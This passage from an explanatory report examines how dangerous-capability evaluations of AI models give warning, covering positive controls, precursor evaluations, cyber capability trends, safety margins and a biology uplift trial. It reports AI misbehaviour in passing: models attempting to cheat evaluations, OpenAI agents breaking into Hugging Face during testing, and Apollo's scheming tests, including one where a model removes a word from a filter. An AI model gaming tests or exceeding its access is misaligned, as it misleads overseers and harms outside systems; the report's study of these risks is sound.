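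If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. The test must succeed often against dangerous models and usually fail against acceptable ones. The team must also count the campaign as one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because each prompt builds on earlier answers.

Estimating the 90% figure requires a positive control, meaning a model known to have the dangerous ability. Testers run the same procedure on it and record how often they find the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate. Without the rate, a reader cannot tell whether a model with a clean result lacks the ability or the test missed it. The method is of limited use for early warning because no positive control exists for an ability that no model yet has.

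### A clean result as missing lagging evidence

The limits of elicitation and forecasting lead to a more general argument about what a clean result can tell a developer:

1. A test can detect a capability only if the model already has it and the testers manage to draw it out.
2. A positive finding is therefore lagging evidence of the capability.
3. A clean result means that no such finding has occurred yet.
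4. The absence of a finding so far gives no assurance about the next model, or about the same model with better tools.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the delay mathematically. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and assume that a test aimed above the model's true level always fails. The highest level that the tests detect is then a lower bound on the true level. Let y be the true level, y* the threshold and r the sensitivity of the tests. If r is constant, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is

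P = 1 − exp(−r(y − y*)).

When the model reaches the threshold, y equals y* and the probability is zero. It reaches one half only when the model has passed the threshold by 0.69/r. More sensitive tests shorten this delay but cannot give advance notice. This follows from the assumption that tests never give false alarms, but real tests can. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its evaluations attempted it, so an apparent success may come from exploiting the test environment. Testers have to examine how the model succeeded before they treat its score as a lower bound.

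Developers try to make up for the delay with precursor evaluations, which test for simpler abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee this order. The dangerous ability may follow the simpler one so soon that both appear between two rounds of testing. Both may also appear together if they have a common cause, such as a new training method or a better way of eliciting the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken".

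A developer that relies on results from an earlier version of a model can miss a new capability, even if the newer version is not a new generation. No model had completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks, until the institute tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

### When a clean result is good evidence

Evaluators can discover a capability after a model has acquired it but before it causes harm. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). The model already had the ability, but OpenAI could decide on safeguards before giving the public access. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough testing could protect against misuse, even if an ability appears suddenly, provided nobody steals the model first.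 They do not think testing works for a model that might act against its developer, because such a model could cause harm during training or internal use, before the tests are finished.

This reply is stronger for positive findings than for clean ones. If testers miss an ability, outsiders may discover it after the developer releases the model. The developer can still restrict access if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

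The stronger defence of clean results is that when a powerful test finds no capability, this is evidence that the model lacks it. Kaur's calculation shows that the strength of the evidence depends on how often the test would have found the capability if it were there. Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence of its absence, which goes too far as a general rule. Their own paper describes an important exception. To assess misuse, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and they can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task or testing a version that does not refuse requests. Testers could plausibly outdo amateurs this way, but it is much harder to establish that they could outdo a government with secret tools and large resources.

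Access to a version without safeguards matters because a refusal can look like inability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies test models before and after adding safeguards. They consider it strong evidence of minimal risk if the unprotected model shows no dangerous capability and the protected one reliably refuses harmful requests. They add that testing gives only a lower bound on the risk.

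Plotting scores against computing budget can also strengthen a clean result. On AISI's simulated corporate attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving with more computation while still far from completing the attack, and McFadyen and colleagues concluded that it had probably reached the limit of its ability. A plateau like this is better evidence than a single low score because it makes a lack of computation an unlikely explanation. Better supporting software might still have raised the limit.

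AISI thinks the argument from inability is good for systems with low enough abilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach a dangerous threshold. A modest elicitation gap can change the conclusion when a model almost succeeds at a task, but matters little when the model fails even the easy parts.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported a prediction that evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris made in early 2025, that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By February 2026, this had come true in biology, where Anthropic had a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In those cases, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

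## Whether evaluations have given warning in practice

### A check on precursor evaluations

A precursor evaluation gives useful warning only if models succeed at it before they acquire the dangerous ability. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares one set of precursor evaluations with later tests of the dangerous ability, in-context scheming. A model schemes in this sense if it uses deception or subversion to pursue a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want.

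In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that it thought scheming would require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one test, a model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice the problem and take the word off the filter's list. The instructions explain the filter and name the file to edit in the easy version, but give no hint in the hard version. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, also in easy, medium and hard versions.

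Apollo then ran every evaluation 100 times on each of 22 models. The easy precursors were somewhat useful for predicting scheming scores, but the hard ones were either no help or misleading. Apollo also looked for a warning threshold, a precursor score below which no model would do well on the scheming tests. Some thresholds missed few models, but often only because the scheming score that counted as dangerous was set very high, such as at 0.85. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

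The hard precursors failed partly because of their design. Solving one typically required a single unexpected insight, such as checking whether something was altering the model's own output, and even very capable models often scored zero. A precursor cannot give early warning if it is harder than the ability it is meant to precede.

Apollo describes the work as a research note on a small set of evaluations and advises against drawing broad conclusions from it. The scheming tests partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, not only whether it could, which may have weakened the relationship between precursor and scheming scores. The comparison also favoured the precursors, because Apollo could see afterwards which scheming tests they predicted best. Comparing scores across models does not show how many months of notice a precursor would have given. Apollo recommends testing for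 the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

### Trends in hacking ability

Testers can already measure hacking directly, so any advance warning must come from the trend in scores. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

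Other estimates also depend heavily on the period they cover. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR, who introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI calculates from METR's later results that the doubling time for software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Over two years, Lyptus's slower rate gives roughly a fivefold increase and its faster rate more than an eighteenfold increase. A forecaster who gave equal weight to the whole record would have badly underestimated recent progress.

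AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction. The February estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A shortage of difficult tasks is a bigger problem. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight token limit. AISI could tell that the model was above the trend but not precisely how far. METR has a similar problem with the abilities needed for AI research, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly hard to measure.

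### Whether Mythos Preview was on trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit flaws in software. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

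Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. After Anthropic gave selected companies the model to secure their software, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may have come from more searching. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, and reported four false positives.

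Chris Meserole told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that the latest capabilities were in line with long-term trends and "should not have come as a surprise". He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers fund and whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, so he has an interest in how the public sees their models. He cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. He also pointed to a series of vulnerabilities that AI systems had found since 2024.

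These findings are largely compatible. Meserole's examples concern software engineering and finding flaws, while the jump Epoch AI measured was mainly in exploiting them. SWE-bench Verified also could not have shown a large jump above a forecast of 87%, because its maximum is 100%. Meserole's evidence shows that it was reasonable to expect much stronger hacking models by 2026, but not that anyone could have predicted how well Mythos Preview would exploit flaws.

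Progress may also be accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, although the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress.

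### Warnings before and after release

AISI's latest result, published in December 2026, is a success rate on a simulated attack, so it does not update the doubling time. The simulation, Zero Energy, reproduces the network of a fictional company and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

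Although AISI had tested hacking ability for years and knew that progress was accelerating, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027.

Hard tests take a long time to build, which is part of the difficulty. AISI and its partners needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have slightly more than doubled while they worked. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the ability was at least two months old when AISI reported it.

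Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, because the model had performed so strongly in the company's own preliminary evaluations. This gave outsiders some warning, but only of an ability that the model probably already had.

The record on automated AI research is less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the warning should have come almost four months before Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

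### How large a safety margin needs to be

Developers can allow for progress between tests by using a safety margin, which is the distance between the score that triggers action and the level they think dangerous. If ability doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

g = 2^(t/d).

Suppose a developer tests every six months and acts when a model reaches half the dangerous time horizon. In the worst case, a model falls just short of that trigger at one test, so the developer does nothing until the next. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 1.7-fold between the tests and reaches 84% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold and ends up 21% above the dangerous level.

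A twofold margin lasts exactly one doubling time, and the developer needs some of that time to act. The table gives the smallest adequate margin in three situations. The last row illustrates the margin an unexpected jump would require by applying Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview to the time horizon.

| Situation | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
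| Six months between tests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Six months between tests and two more to prepare safeguards | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Six months between tests, and the next model is seven months ahead of trend | 3.1 | 6.8 |

A developer that used AISI's November estimate to choose its margin would have found that margin too small by February, because the estimate had changed. The token budget can matter just as much, since raising it made AISI's measured time horizon about seven times as long.

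Many thresholds use the percentage of tasks solved, which may not rise steadily. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. If a developer had considered 60% dangerous and planned to act at 30%, the easy challenges would have given it no reason to act on the older model, and the newer one would already have passed the dangerous level. On the medium challenges, the newer model would only just have triggered action. Since the models are the same in both cases, the protection provided by the gap between the two levels depends on the test as well as on the speed of progress.

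More frequent testing would reduce the margin a developer needs, but it costs more. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used METR's time-horizon data to simulate testing on a limited budget and found that current practice could substantially delay detection. Bova recommends wider use of METR's statistical method for estimating time horizons, which reduced the delays in the simulations. A developer cannot determine the dangerous level from a better estimate or a larger margin, because that level depends on how the ability leads to harm.

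### From capability to harm

An ability causes harm only if someone uses it or the model acts on it, and capability evaluation scores don't measure whether a model will act on its abilities. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal capability evaluation.

Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations, and that unsophisticated criminals had profited from AI-generated ransomware. These reports show that misuse happens, but not how much it increases when a model's score rises. The Zero Energy test had no human defenders, and AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a model's success there is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence that an ordinary user could use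 the model to break into a well-defended company.

Researchers have measured the effect of AI on people more directly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the trial, 77 participants could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without instruction on five tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models had no safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

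The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI access was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

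The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI models, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI access got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the interval includes both.

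Leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so the trial is good evidence that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts write many of the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Forty percent of participants with AI access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching a demonstration.

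Experts also overestimated the effect. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI access. Todd's review found that forecasters had underestimated AI models' capabilities, but here they overestimated what beginners would achieve with the models. A developer that raises its forecast of a model's scores therefore cannot assume that the danger from novices rises proportionally.

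The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the trial, for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Better models could prevent many of the DNA sequence errors that held participants back, but it is less clear how much they would help with the manual work.
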